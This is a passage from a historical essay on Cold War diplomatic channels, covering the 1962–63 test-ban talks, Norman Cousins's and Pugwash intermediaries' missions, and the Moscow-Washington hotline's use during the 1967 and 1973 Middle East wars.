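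Three American and three Soviet scientists at the London conference proposed doing this with automatic stations, according to The Press' *A-Test Ban* (1962). These "black boxes" would contain sealed recording equipment and stand unattended in areas with many earthquakes. The Federation of American Scientists' newsletter explained that the equipment and data collection would be under some form of international control, or control by the other side. The Soviet signatories included Igor Tamm and Yuri Riznichenko, a seismologist who had presented his government's research plans at official talks in Geneva in 1960.

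Harold Macmillan told the British Parliament that the boxes might reduce the number of unexplained tremors but could not replace inspection. He said the two countries would need a very large number of them and that someone might tamper with the instruments. His point about numbers was supported by Hans Bethe's 1960 estimate that it might take 600 stations in the Soviet Union to detect 20-kiloton explosions if testers muffled them by setting them off in large underground cavities.

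Within three months the Soviet government had adopted the idea and named three sites. In a letter of 19 December 1962, Khrushchev also accepted two or three inspections a year. He mistakenly believed that he was meeting American terms on both points.

### Two misunderstandings

Khrushchev described the black boxes as a British proposal to which the United States had agreed. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal discussed by some American scientists. None of those Americans represented the government or had consulted responsible officials, and none was a seismologist. Their signatures meant only that the idea "justified further study".

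Kennedy did not reject the boxes, but the three Soviet sites all lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes, where the instruments would be most useful for telling earthquakes from explosions. He asked for several stations around Kamchatka and several around Tashkent, and suggested that others in Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan might reduce the number on Soviet soil. Khrushchev agreed in January to move two of the three.

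Khrushchev misread the scientists' statement, perhaps because he assumed that American scientists, like Soviet ones, could hardly have signed such a document if their government objected. Riznichenko knew how closely Moscow controlled what its experts could offer. At the Geneva talks in May 1960, he spoke of nuclear explosions that "will have to be carried out by us" for research. Two days later, the head of his delegation announced that the Soviet Union would hold none and that Riznichenko had meant the American ones. Later that month, after the Paris summit collapsed over the American U-2 spy flights, a Soviet diplomat said there was no need for a Soviet research programme. Jacobson and Stein report that this embarrassed the Soviet scientists.

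The misunderstanding about numbers did more damage. Khrushchev thought that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister that two to four inspections might be enough. Dean insisted that he had mentioned only eight to ten. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, may have added to the confusion when he discussed the problem that autumn with Yevgeny Fedorov, who had led the Soviet experts at Geneva in 1958. By later American accounts, Wiesner suggested that a Soviet offer of three or four could start a negotiation that would end somewhere in the middle. If Fedorov reported three or four as a figure Washington would accept, Khrushchev would have mistaken a suggested opening offer for an American commitment.

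Nobody has established which conversation misled him, and he may have exaggerated his surprise as a bargaining tactic. But he treated the offer as a real sacrifice in his letter to Kennedy on 7 January, writing that inspection was unnecessary and that he had accepted two or three visits only "for the sake of reaching agreement". When Soviet and American officials met that month, the Americans asked for eight to ten visits. They later came down to seven, the Soviets stayed at three, and the talks stalled.

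The deadlock was mainly political and had little to do with seismology. According to Jacobson and Stein, several members of Congress concluded after hearings in 1960 that an inspection team had almost no chance of finding proof of a secret test. The difference between three visits and seven mattered because two-thirds of the Senate had to approve a treaty and Khrushchev had already had to defend the first three at home.

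### Cousins and Khrushchev

Cousins first saw Khrushchev in mid-December 1962, on behalf of the pope, who wanted the release of Josyf Slipyj, a Ukrainian Catholic archbishop whom the Soviets had imprisoned since 1945. Cousins said he got the task because the Dartmouth Conferences had given him access in Moscow and because he had relayed the pope's questions from Andover. In Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Dartmouth Gives Its Name to US Soviet Understanding*, he called the mission a direct consequence of the Andover discussions.

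Khrushchev was unenthusiastic and said Slipyj had collaborated with the Nazis. When he asked why he should let the archbishop go, Cousins replied that it would be a decent thing to do. Early in 1963 Ambassador Dobrynin telephoned to say Slipyj was free and to ask where the Vatican wanted him delivered. This was the clearest success of any private messenger in this period.

Khrushchev sent his letter on inspections less than a week after that first conversation, but Cousins probably did not prompt it, since Soviet diplomats had already named the sites for the black boxes. Cousins's second visit, in April 1963, had more to do with the test ban. Kennedy wanted him to convince Khrushchev that the confusion over the number of inspections was an honest mistake. According to Cousins's later published account, Khrushchev complained at length that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three inspections,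 only for the Americans to demand eight and make him look foolish. He said he would not ask his ministers again, but that he was willing to believe in Kennedy's good faith and make a fresh start, and that the next move was up to the president.

Cousins reported this to Kennedy on 22 April and urged him to try a dramatically new approach to the Russians. He also sent suggestions to the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen. On 10 June, at American University in Washington, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He announced that senior officials would meet in Moscow to discuss a test ban, and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Khrushchev later told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that the speech was the best by any American president since Roosevelt.

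Cousins can claim some credit for the speech's tone and perhaps its timing. His report on Khrushchev's anger was valuable because a Soviet diplomat would probably not have described his leader as humiliated. He deserves less credit for the negotiation itself. A week before Cousins returned to the White House, Kennedy and Macmillan had agreed on a joint letter proposing to send senior representatives to Moscow. Macmillan had been pressing Kennedy for months, and in May senators introduced a resolution in favour of a partial ban.

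### Ten days in Moscow

The American, British and Soviet delegations began work on 15 July 1963 and initialled the treaty on 25 July. They could move so quickly because they left out underground tests, which removed the dispute about inspectors and black boxes. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and anywhere else if the radioactive debris spreads beyond the borders of the country responsible. It provides for no inspections or control organisation.

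This solution had come from governments. Kennedy and Macmillan had offered a ban on atmospheric tests without international inspection in September 1961. That November the Soviets proposed a treaty covering the same three environments as the eventual one, plus a halt to underground tests while talks continued. The Western governments put forward a draft partial ban in August 1962, before the Pugwash conference in London opened. Khrushchev removed the remaining obstacle on 2 July 1963, when he said in East Berlin that he would sign a partial ban without the underground halt. Jacobson and Stein note that there were not even any Soviet seismologists available in Moscow for the Americans to consult.

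Khrushchev had his own reasons to settle. The missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and he wrote to Kennedy in December that ending tests was "a far simpler question" than Cuba. He was also quarrelling with China, which wanted its own bomb and opposed a ban. Soviet and Chinese officials held bitter talks in Moscow during the same weeks. With the drafts ready and both leaders willing, a treaty would very probably have followed in 1963 or soon afterwards without help from Cousins or Pugwash.

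The black-box proposal may still have been useful, because it brought the Soviets back to accepting inspections in principle, which they had rejected a year earlier, and gave the two governments something to negotiate about immediately after the crisis. But it also encouraged Khrushchev to take a political risk by relying on support that did not exist. If the governments had gone straight to a partial ban in the winter, they might have finished sooner.

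The treaty clearly helped Pugwash. The press statement in its conference proceedings (Pugwash, 1963) describes the friendly atmosphere in Dubrovnik that September. Four Americans and four Soviets submitted a joint paper there on banning nuclear weapons in orbit, and a working group proposed exchanging seismic records as a step towards ending underground tests too. The governments did not agree on a ban covering underground tests until 1996, and that treaty has never entered into force.

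### From Pugwash to Hanoi

The Dubrovnik participants also included Herbert Marcovitch, a biologist at the Pasteur Institute in Paris who sat on the Continuing Committee. Henry Kissinger, who had been at the Cambridge conference the year before, attended as an observer. By 1967 he was advising the American government on Vietnam.

The United States had been bombing North Vietnam since 1965 to force it to stop supporting the war in the South. Washington wanted something in return for stopping, but Hanoi refused to negotiate while the bombing continued. In a January 1967 note reproduced in the *Pentagon Papers Part VI C 3*, Hanoi demanded "the unconditional cessation of bombing and all other acts of war" before it would discuss even where and when the two sides might meet.

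That June, at a small Pugwash meeting in Paris, Kissinger and others discussed whether the group could help start talks. Marcovitch was willing to go to Hanoi but had no connections there, so he brought in Raymond Aubrac, an engineer and hero of the French Resistance who worked for the UN's food agency in Rome and did not belong to Pugwash. Ho Chi Minh, now the North Vietnamese president, had stayed at Aubrac's house near Paris in 1946 and become godfather to his daughter. Pugwash linked Kissinger to Marcovitch, but the links from Marcovitch to Aubrac and from Aubrac to Ho were personal friendships.

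The two men arrived in Hanoi on 24 July. An essay posted on Almendron describes their visit to Ho as largely ceremonial, but their talk with the prime minister, Pham Van Dong, as substantive. Dong repeated that his government could not negotiate while the Americans were bombing, but added that the Americans would not have to announce a halt. President Johnson could therefore stop the bombing without appearing to give in, and Dong indicated that negotiations could follow. This was a modest change from January.

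Washington code-named the channel "Pennsylvania". On 17 and 18 August Kissinger met the Frenchmen in Paris and gave them a new proposal. The United States would stop the bombing if this would "lead promptly to productive discussions" and if North Vietnam would "not take advantage" of the halt. The second condition meant that Hanoi was not to use the pause to send more men and supplies to the South.

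The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that the messengers thought a second "if" in the offer would put the North Vietnamese off, and suggested a phrase that Kissinger translated as "with the understanding that". He recommended the change, and the State Department accepted it by telegram on 18 August. Few unofficial messengers have edited a government's offer so directly. They knew what wording would offend Hanoi, but they had little room to change the offer itself. The condition stayed in more polite wording, although Hanoi had asked for a halt without conditions.

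### The bombing around Hanoi

Marcovitch and Aubrac planned to return to North Vietnam within days. Before they could leave, American aircraft hit targets in and around Hanoi between 21 and 23 August, in some of the heaviest raids of the war. Washington had approved many of these targets earlier, but bad weather had delayed the attacks. Officials had arranged to keep aircraft at least ten miles from the centre of Hanoi for the visit, but only from 24 August. By then North Vietnam had refused the Frenchmen visas, saying the city was too dangerous.

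Instead, the two men gave the message to Mai Van Bo, Hanoi's representative in Paris, on 25 August. Bo met Marcovitch repeatedly over the following weeks but would not see Kissinger. In September Hanoi rejected the offer as an "ultimatum", pointing out that it had come just after an escalation of the attacks and under the threat of more. The Americans extended the limit on bombing around Hanoi but kept bombing elsewhere, including around the port of Haiphong. Officials in Washington who considered the limit a generous signal saw no contradiction in this, but to the North Vietnamese the United States was talking of peace while attacking another city.

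Johnson made the substance of the offer public in a speech in San Antonio, Texas, on 29 September, while the secret exchanges continued. On 20 October Bo refused to see Marcovitch again, saying there was nothing new to discuss. The following day tens of thousands of people marched on the Pentagon to protest against the war. The Almendron essay suggests that Johnson had approved the contact partly to placate such protesters, knowing he could resume the bombing if nothing came of it.

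The August raids were a serious mistake because they made it look as though the messengers' government contacts either could not control the air force or did not want to. It is less clear that the raids prevented negotiations. North Vietnam was already planning the large offensive it launched in January 1968, and its leaders had good reason to wait for the result. The two sides still disagreed about whether a bombing halt would have conditions. Without the raids, Marcovitch and Aubrac would probably have reached Hanoi, had another good conversation with Dong, and then met the same difficulty.

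The Spectator (1974) nevertheless credited Pugwash with helping to start the Paris peace talks. The talks opened in May 1968, after the offensive had shaken American opinion and Johnson had stopped bombing most of the North. The claim has some basis, because the formula drafted for "Pennsylvania" remained the public American position in the meantime. But Johnson's decision to limit the bombing, which brought the North Vietnamese to the talks, was unilateral, and he announced it on television.

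### Access and authority

Cousins talked with Khrushchev for hours, and Aubrac could visit a president whom no American official could reach. Neither man gained this access through technical expertise. The Dartmouth Conferences had made Cousins known in Moscow, and Aubrac had once lent Ho a room. Ruth Adams, who helped to organise Pugwash from its first conference, said in *Interview with Ruth Adams* (Spencer, 1995) that it had "always tried to work through the official government negotiators". The search for a route to Hanoi was therefore unusual for Pugwash and required an outsider.

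The Frenchmen failed with a message approved word by word in Washington, while Cousins, who carried mainly impressions and encouragement, probably helped a little. The governments' aims explain the difference. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted a test ban and needed a way past an embarrassment, so it was useful for each to hear that the other was sincere. Johnson and the North Vietnamese leaders each still expected to improve their position by fighting, and better communication could make this clear to them without changing it.

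Authorisation mattered most when people wrongly assumed it. The six scientists in London were open about speaking only for themselves, yet Khrushchev thought the Americans among them spoke for Kennedy. Kissinger avoided this problem in 1967 by clearing the text with the State Department, though he largely stopped doing so when he opened his own channel to Dobrynin two years later. But clearing a text did not commit the rest of the government to act consistently with it, even though the pilots over Hanoi took their orders from the same president.

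Goodwill alone was enough to free Slipyj, an elderly archbishop. Khrushchev could release him with an order, gave up almost nothing by doing so, and agreed when a man he liked appealed to his decency. He could not settle the number of inspections this way, because he had to answer to his colleagues and Kennedy had to answer to the Senate.

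## The hotline in the Six-Day War of June 1967

On 5 June 1967 Israel attacked Egypt, and by the end of the day it was also fighting Jordan and Syria. The Soviet Union had armed Egypt and Syria, and the United States was Israel's closest friend, so the war could have drawn them both in. During the next six days Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, and President Johnson wrote to each other over the hotline, which no leader had yet used in a crisis. In October 1962 a letter between Moscow and Washington could take half a day to arrive, but over the hotline all but one of Kosygin's messages took three to twelve minutes, and the other took 27.

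### An idea from 1958

*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the hotline to 1958, when Thomas Schelling, the arms control theorist, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, suggested to American officials a direct line between the American and Soviet leaders. In 1960 Gorkin raised the idea with Khrushchev and with Kennedy, then a presidential candidate, and both were interested.

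The idea of a direct link between the two governments made little progress for two years. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, recommended proposing a telephone link at the Vienna summit of June 1961, but the Americans did not bring it up. The Berlin crisis that summer revived the idea in the State Department. The United States formally proposed a link in April 1962, and in June the Soviet Union included one in a draft treaty it submitted to the disarmament conference in Geneva. The negotiations then stalled until after the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans put forward their hotline proposal in December, and the two governments signed the agreement in June 1963.

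Both leaders had liked the idea of a direct line since 1960, so they did not need the missile crisis to convince them. The crisis made a minor proposal urgent and gave the governments a reason to separate it from the larger, stalled disarmament plans. Schelling and Gorkin deserve some credit for the speed of the agreement, since officials already had drafts to work from. But a direct line is a fairly obvious remedy for slow letters, and somebody would almost certainly have suggested one after October 1962.

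Rusk had recommended a telephone, but the governments chose a teletype, a machine that prints at one end what an operator types at the other. They feared that two leaders talking through interpreters might lose their tempers, phrase something badly or decide too quickly. A written message would give each leader time to think before replying. Simon and Simon list many intended uses for the line, including explaining accidents, signalling urgency, stating intentions and even negotiating.

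The link opened on 30 August 1963. According to *Hot Line*, a page on the website The Liberty Incident, the two sides then used it only to exchange New Year's greetings.

### Silence before the war

The crisis began on 12 May 1967, when the Soviet leadership falsely told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. President Nasser expelled the United Nations peacekeepers from the Sinai peninsula and sent in his own army. On 22 May he declared that he would close the Straits of Tiran, through which Israeli ships reached the Red Sea. Israel regarded this as an act of war, and the United States had promised ten years earlier to support free passage.

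On 27 and 28 May, Kosygin and Johnson exchanged letters through their embassies rather than the hotline. Kosygin accused the Americans of complicity with Israel and warned that Soviet restraint had limits. Johnson asked him to act in parallel to calm the two sides and received no answer.

Historians disagree about what the Soviet leaders wanted. Traditionalists, as Simon and Simon call them, think the leaders wanted peace throughout, though some add that they blundered. Revisionists think the leaders engineered a confrontation and meant to give the Arab states limited military help. Simon and Simon compare the hotline messages with both accounts. They think the Soviet leaders' failure to use the hotline before 5 June supports the revisionists, because a government trying to prevent a war would have used it.

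This is weak evidence, since Johnson did not use the line either, even though he was trying to stop Israel from attacking. Both governments may have thought the hotline was for use only once a war had started.

### The first message

The leaders sent 19 messages between 5 and 10 June. The Office of the Historian counts 20, because the White House also used the line to repeat a telegram from Rusk to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko.

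| Date | From Kosygin | From Johnson | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | 1 | 1 | the duty to stop the fighting |
| 6 June | 2 | 2 | terms of a ceasefire |
| 7 June | 1 | 1 | getting both sides to obey it |
| 8 June | 2 | 3 | Israeli withdrawal; the attack on the USS *Liberty* |
| 9 June | 0 | 0 | |
| 10 June | 3 | 3 | the Soviet threat over Syria |

None of the messages was longer than 500 words. Kosygin's averaged 99 words in Russian and Johnson's 167 in English. Russian has no articles, which explains part of the difference, but the Soviet messages were also drier. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, was in session throughout the war, and Simon and Simon think it probably settled the text of most or all of the Soviet messages.

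Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, woke Johnson at 4:35 a.m. on 5 June (all times are Washington time) with news of the fighting. Rusk's telegram to Gromyko left at 5:25. Kosygin's first message followed at 7:47, and nobody has established whether Gromyko had seen the telegram by then.

The American terminal was in the Pentagon, so Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, telephoned the president. Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* reprints the official documents, including this conversation. Although the line was nearly four years old, the two men still had to work out where everyone should go. McNamara said that Kosygin was "allegedly" at the other end and wanted to know if Johnson was in the room. When Johnson asked what the Soviets would want to do next, McNamara said he didn't know.

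Kosygin wrote that all the great powers had a duty to end the conflict, and hoped that the United States would use its influence on Israel. Johnson replied at 8:57. He agreed, promised to use all his influence, and asked for Soviet support in the UN Security Council.

The only misunderstanding that morning was over how to address Kosygin. The American operators had asked the Soviet operators and, following their answer, sent a message to "Comrade Kosygin". The Soviets wondered whether the president was making fun of them. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, was at the Moscow end that day and guessed what had happened.

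Simon and Simon suspect that the Soviets had drafted Kosygin's message before the war, to gain time while the Arab armies fought. Soviet intelligence had warned that a war was coming, and Kosygin had inspected the hotline machine beforehand and said he might need it soon. The message was oddly vague, and it mentioned only Israel and Egypt although Jordan and Syria had been fighting for hours.

The case is weaker than it looks. A prime minister who expects a war will check his emergency line whether or not he wants the war. Rusk's telegram, sent at about the time the Politburo met, also mentioned only Israel and Egypt, so a Soviet draft from that meeting might well have done the same. Simon and Simon themselves acknowledge that Moscow may not have known how far the fighting had spread. A few days later, CIA analysts took the quick first contact as a sign that the Soviets planned no confrontation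 with the United States. If they were right, it hardly mattered that Kosygin said little.

### How the ceasefire lost its second half

Kosygin was more specific the next morning. In a message that reached Washington at 5:43, he asked Johnson to support an immediate ceasefire and the withdrawal of all troops behind the armistice lines, which had been the borders before the war.

Johnson sent his answer at 10:21, nearly five hours after Kosygin had written. In *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, Johnson complained that the Security Council had wasted a day and quoted a draft resolution that the American ambassador to the UN, Arthur Goldberg, had given his Soviet counterpart, Nikolai Fedorenko, the night before. The draft too called for a ceasefire and a "prompt withdrawal", but without prejudice to anyone's claims, so that Nasser could not use it to justify closing the straits.

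The two leaders were therefore fairly close, but any resolution had to pass in New York, and Fedorenko could agree to nothing without instructions. At about ten o'clock the previous evening, he had asked for a break to consult Moscow. It was early morning there, and the Politburo had gone to bed after deciding what Kosygin should write. No one sent Kosygin's message for about ten hours. By the time Johnson's reply reached Moscow, Goldberg and Fedorenko were already meeting, so Goldberg himself told Fedorenko what Johnson had written to Kosygin.

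That afternoon a Soviet deputy foreign minister ignored the usual secrecy and telephoned New York on an open line to say that new orders were coming. Fedorenko was to accept the American draft or, if he could not get it, a ceasefire alone.

The second option suited Washington better by then because the Israeli army was winning. At 4 p.m. Rostow passed Johnson a staff memorandum with a covering note suggesting that a simple ceasefire "might be the best answer", since the United States could then use the position on the ground to negotiate a lasting peace. The Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* quotes the note. Fedorenko agreed to a simple ceasefire soon after five, and the Security Council adopted it unanimously with no mention of withdrawal.

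Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, was in Washington that week and sat in on the drafting. The State Department has published a record of his recollections from the following year. He thought the Americans would probably have accepted the version with withdrawal, and he recalled that everyone in the White House Situation Room was surprised and elated when Fedorenko settled for less. He thought Fedorenko did so because the Russians had "suffered from a communications problem".

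Kosygin wrote again at 6:07 p.m., and Thompson also believed he was trying to back away from what Fedorenko had just accepted. Simon and Simon read the message as a plain acceptance, which Johnson already knew about. Fedorenko's orders support their reading, because Moscow had allowed him to accept the simple ceasefire. Either way, Kosygin gained nothing by writing. Johnson replied at 8:23 that "our Ambassadors agreed to a very short resolution" and that the Council had passed it.

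So the Soviet Union had the world's fastest link to the White House but could reach its own delegation only slowly. This probably harmed its allies considerably, because a resolution demanding withdrawal would have strengthened their claim to the land Israel was taking. Israel might have ignored such a demand, though, since it also delayed obeying the ceasefire.

Johnson's message did help to counter Radio Cairo's allegation that aircraft from American carriers were helping Israel. Mobs had attacked American missions, the Soviet press was repeating the allegation, and complaints from American diplomats had had little effect. Johnson pointed out that Kosygin knew where the carriers were, because Soviet ships had been following them since 2 June. After receiving the message, Moscow asked the crews of its ships in the Mediterranean whether American planes had taken part. They answered that none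 had, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet media.

However, Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry. The Americans continued to worry about what Moscow believed, and Johnson was still asking for a public denial on 10 June.

### The attack on the *Liberty*

On 8 June, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. At first the Americans did not know who had attacked the ship. The US Sixth Fleet ordered its carriers *America* and *Saratoga* to launch eight armed aircraft with a fighter escort. Soviet ships were watching the carriers, and two days earlier Egypt had accused the United States of bombing it. Moscow could easily have mistaken American warplanes heading for Egypt for the start of an intervention.

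Foy Kohler of the State Department telephoned the Soviet chargé in Washington at 10:15 to explain. At 11:17, after Israel had admitted the attack and apologised, Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that the aircraft's "sole purpose" was to investigate, and asked him to inform the "proper parties". Kosygin replied at 12:20 that he had passed the message to Nasser, whose government had just broken off relations with the United States.

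Thompson called this a very successful use of the line and said it had made a big impression on the Russians. Rostow told the president that the line had been created partly for such cases. Simon and Simon agree, and add that Kosygin first heard of the attack from Johnson's message, even though the embassy had the news an hour earlier.

The documents reprinted by Jewish Virtual Library make the episode look a little less impressive. The pilots were investigating, but the fleet's commander had also authorised them to use force, "including destruction", to protect the ship. He had ordered them back at 10:40, more than half an hour before Johnson's message left Washington, so the flight was already over or nearly over when Johnson reassured Kosygin about it.

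A clash was therefore unlikely even without the hotline. But the Soviets could not have known about the recall, and if the planes had still been on their way, the same message would have arrived in time. Johnson also lost nothing by sending it, and it gave Kosygin a reason to believe him two days later, when much more was at stake.

### The threat of 10 June

Israel invaded the Golan Heights in Syria on 9 June. Moscow cared more about Syria than about Egypt. That evening the Soviet Union and its allies announced that they would do everything necessary to help the Arab countries if Israel did not withdraw. The next morning the Soviet Union broke off relations with Israel, and about two hours later Kosygin wrote to Johnson.

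The table gives the times from the Office of the Historian.

| | Sent | Received by Johnson | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosygin | 8:48 | 9:05 | Israel must stop within hours, or the Soviet Union will act |
| Johnson | 9:39 | | Israel has promised to stop and reports that the firing has ended |
| Kosygin | 9:44 | 10:05 | the firing has not ended, and Israel is advancing on Damascus |
| Johnson | 10:58 | | Israel denies this; has Moscow pressed Syria to stop too? |
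| Kosygin | 11:31 | 11:43 | Moscow has contacted Damascus; fighting continues near Kuneitra |
| Johnson | 11:58 | | the fighting appears to be ending |

Kosygin's first message was the most dangerous of the war. He wrote that a "very crucial moment" had arrived, and that if the fighting did not stop in the next few hours, the Soviet Union would make "an independent decision". That decision might bring it into a clash with the United States "which will lead to a grave catastrophe". He proposed warning Israel of "necessary actions", "including military", and asked for Johnson's views.

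Harold Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record* gives CIA director Richard Helms's recollection of the next three hours. Helms recalled that the president ate breakfast at the table and that people spoke in lower voices than he had ever heard in such a meeting. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it contained the word "military".

The advisers could not tell whether Kosygin meant his threat. Some worried that he was testing them and that a polite answer would look like a retreat. Thompson worried instead that the Soviets might think the United States wanted to bring down the Syrian government. Johnson answered calmly. He described the pressure Washington had put on Israel overnight and made no threat of his own.

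The Americans also did not know what was happening in Syria. The United States no longer had an embassy in Damascus, so Helms tried to find friendly countries that did. Israel said it had stopped attacking, but Kosygin, who was hearing from the Syrians, wrote that it was still using aircraft, artillery and tanks. Most people in the room suspected that Kosygin was right. A little after ten, Nicholas Katzenbach, the under-secretary of state, told the Israeli ambassador that Washington had passed on Israel's assurances to Moscow and that they "had better be" true, or American credibility would suffer.

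The best news came from a television broadcast of the Security Council meeting in New York, which showed that Israel had agreed to any arrangements the UN's chief observer proposed and considered the ceasefire to be in effect. McGeorge Bundy, who had returned to the White House to help, drafted a paragraph about this for Johnson's second message, and the crisis was over by noon.

While Johnson was out of the room, McNamara had proposed turning the Sixth Fleet back towards the eastern Mediterranean. Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the move immediately, and Johnson approved it when he returned. The written order went out at 11:22. Kosygin had already dropped the threat in his second message at 9:44, when he asked Johnson only to do everything possible to stop the fighting. These times support Simon and Simon's doubt that the fleet moved in time to make the Soviets back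 down, although some historians credit it with doing so.

He probably did not expect to carry out the threat, though that is a guess. Simon and Simon cite evidence that the Soviet leaders argued fiercely over how to defend Syria, and they call the threat "not necessarily empty". It may have shortened the war by some hours, because the Americans pressed Israel harder after reading it. But Israel had already told Washington at about three that morning that it intended to stop, and it had nearly finished taking the heights.

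The last exchange also undermines one argument for a written link, that it gives leaders time to think, because they may not use that time. Kosygin said he had read Johnson's first reply, but his own second message left Moscow five minutes after it. Johnson and his advisers spent between 15 and 53 minutes on each of their answers that morning.

### Praise at Glassboro

Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro two weeks later. They disagreed over missile defence and discussed their hotline messages several times. Johnson thanked Kosygin for starting the exchange and said that they had "managed to alleviate the situation". When he suggested a summit every year, Kosygin declined, saying that Johnson could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk.

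Simon and Simon think this praise is only partly deserved. The Soviets used the line to inform and reassure, but also to assign blame, obscure their intentions and threaten war. Simon and Simon conclude that Moscow saw the line as one diplomatic tool among many. They take Kosygin's remark about summits as further evidence, although he may only have been politely avoiding another meeting.

They are too harsh in treating the threat as a misuse of the hotline because it raised tensions, since stating intentions was one of the purposes they list for the line. If the Soviet leaders were really considering intervention, it was much better for Johnson to read about it at nine in the morning than to learn of it from reports of Soviet aircraft. Kosygin would have found a public ultimatum harder to drop an hour later. He could also be sure that Johnson had received his message, and Johnson that it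 came from the Soviet leadership. John Scali and Aleksandr Feklisov could not give each other that assurance over lunch in 1962.

Their practical criticisms are stronger. The line was a clumsy way to negotiate. On 6 June the leaders exchanged general positions hours apart while the two ambassadors in New York settled the wording face to face. The leaders could also exchange messages faster than officials could supply the facts or carry out the decisions. On 10 June the KGB officer Boris Sedov had orders to sound out an American official, Raymond Garthoff, on how Washington would respond to Soviet intervention, but they met for lunch, after the leaders had finished. If the morning had gone badly, the Politburo would have decided without Garthoff's answer. The allies had even less say, because the two leaders could discuss Syria's future in three hours without consulting Syria.

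Johnson and Kosygin therefore depended heavily on whoever was in the room. Thompson could read the Russian and had a good idea of what frightened the Soviets about Syria. Dobrynin knew Americans well enough to see that nobody had meant "Comrade Kosygin" as a joke. Both men were ambassadors who happened to be at home with their leaders instead of at their posts. Their absence left junior diplomats in charge of both embassies during the war, but home was probably the best place for the ambassadors to read hotline messages.

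## The hotline and the October 1973 war

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 to recover land they had lost in 1967. Just before midnight on 24 October, the United States raised the alert level of its forces around the world, including its nuclear forces, because a letter from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet party leader, had led senior officials to think the Soviet Union might send troops to Egypt. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, dictated the letter to Henry Kissinger over the telephone, but popular accounts often call it a hotline message, as does *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a short history by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

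Kissinger, now secretary of state as well as national security adviser, had dealt privately with Dobrynin since 1969 and had just spent two days with Brezhnev in Moscow. The crisis was therefore an unusually favorable test of whether familiarity prevents misunderstandings.

### The talks in Moscow

In mid-October Israeli tanks crossed the Suez Canal and began to threaten the Egyptian army from behind. On 19 October Brezhnev asked President Nixon to send Kissinger to Moscow to arrange a ceasefire. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003) reconstructs what followed from American documents. Kissinger wanted to give the Israelis time to advance. He was dismayed when Nixon told Brezhnev that Kissinger had full authority to negotiate, because he could no longer stall as easily by saying he had to consult the president. Brezhnev told Nixon in a letter that he understood Kissinger would speak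 on Nixon's behalf (reproduced in Dobrynin, *Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft*).

Brezhnev was partly mistaken. Nixon instructed Kissinger to agree with the Soviet Union on the general terms of a Middle East settlement, which both superpowers would then press their allies to accept. Kissinger ignored the instructions because he wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of the peace process.

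Brezhnev and the other Soviet leaders were also careful not to reveal that President Sadat of Egypt was "begging" for a ceasefire. On 21 October Brezhnev and Kissinger drafted a resolution in four hours. The UN Security Council adopted it that night, New York time, as Resolution 338. It called for a ceasefire within twelve hours and for peace talks "under appropriate auspices". Brezhnev took this to mean that both superpowers would take an active part in the talks. Kissinger told him the superpowers would join in at the opening and at critical points, but did not mention his plan to reduce Moscow's role.

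The meeting probably produced a text faster than cables would have. But Sadat was desperate and both superpowers wanted the fighting to end soon, so they would very likely have agreed on something similar without meeting.

### How the ceasefire broke down

A communications failure delayed Kissinger's messages to Israel by several hours. Partly to make up for this, he told Simcha Dinitz, the Israeli ambassador in Washington, that he would understand if Israel needed "some additional time for military dispositions". In Tel Aviv on 22 October, he told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that there would be "no violent protests from Washington" if Israeli forces moved during the night while he was flying home. That afternoon the Israeli chief of staff told him that Israeli forces could finish off Egypt's Third Army, on the canal, in two or three days, and Kissinger did not warn him against trying.

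The ceasefire began that evening. Nobody has established who broke it first, but overnight the Israelis sent large forces across the canal to encircle the Third Army. *The October 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Quandt, 2023) quotes an Israeli cable reporting that Kissinger told Dinitz on 23 October that Washington would not press Israel to return to the previous day's lines. Kissinger later wrote of a "sinking feeling" that he might have emboldened the Israelis.

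According to Kremlin insiders, Brezhnev began to suspect that Kissinger had made a deal in Tel Aviv. There was no formal deal, but his suspicion was closer to the truth than Washington's assurances to him.

### Which messages went by hotline

The table lists the main messages between the two governments. Times are Washington time, and the routes come from Burr and from the archival notes in the Office of the Historian's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*.

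| | Message | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October, 10:40 a.m. | Brezhnev to Kissinger: Israel has broken the ceasefire | Soviet embassy, by telephone |
| 12:36 p.m. | Brezhnev to Nixon: both countries must make Israel stop | hotline |
| 1:10 p.m. | Nixon: Egypt may be at fault, but Washington has insisted that Israel stop | hotline |
| afternoon | Brezhnev to Nixon: a second protest | hotline |
| 5:15 p.m. | Kissinger to Brezhnev: reservations about a new resolution | sent from the White House, exact route unclear |
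| 24 October, morning | Brezhnev to Nixon: Israel is still attacking | Dobrynin |
| 1 p.m. | Nixon: Israel has given assurances | Soviet embassy |
| about 10 p.m. | Brezhnev to Nixon: proposal for joint troops and warning of unilateral action | Dobrynin, by telephone |
| 25 October, 5:40 a.m. | reply in Nixon's name: no troops, but possibly observers | Soviet embassy |
| 3:40 p.m. | Brezhnev to Nixon: 70 Soviet observers are on their way | Dobrynin |
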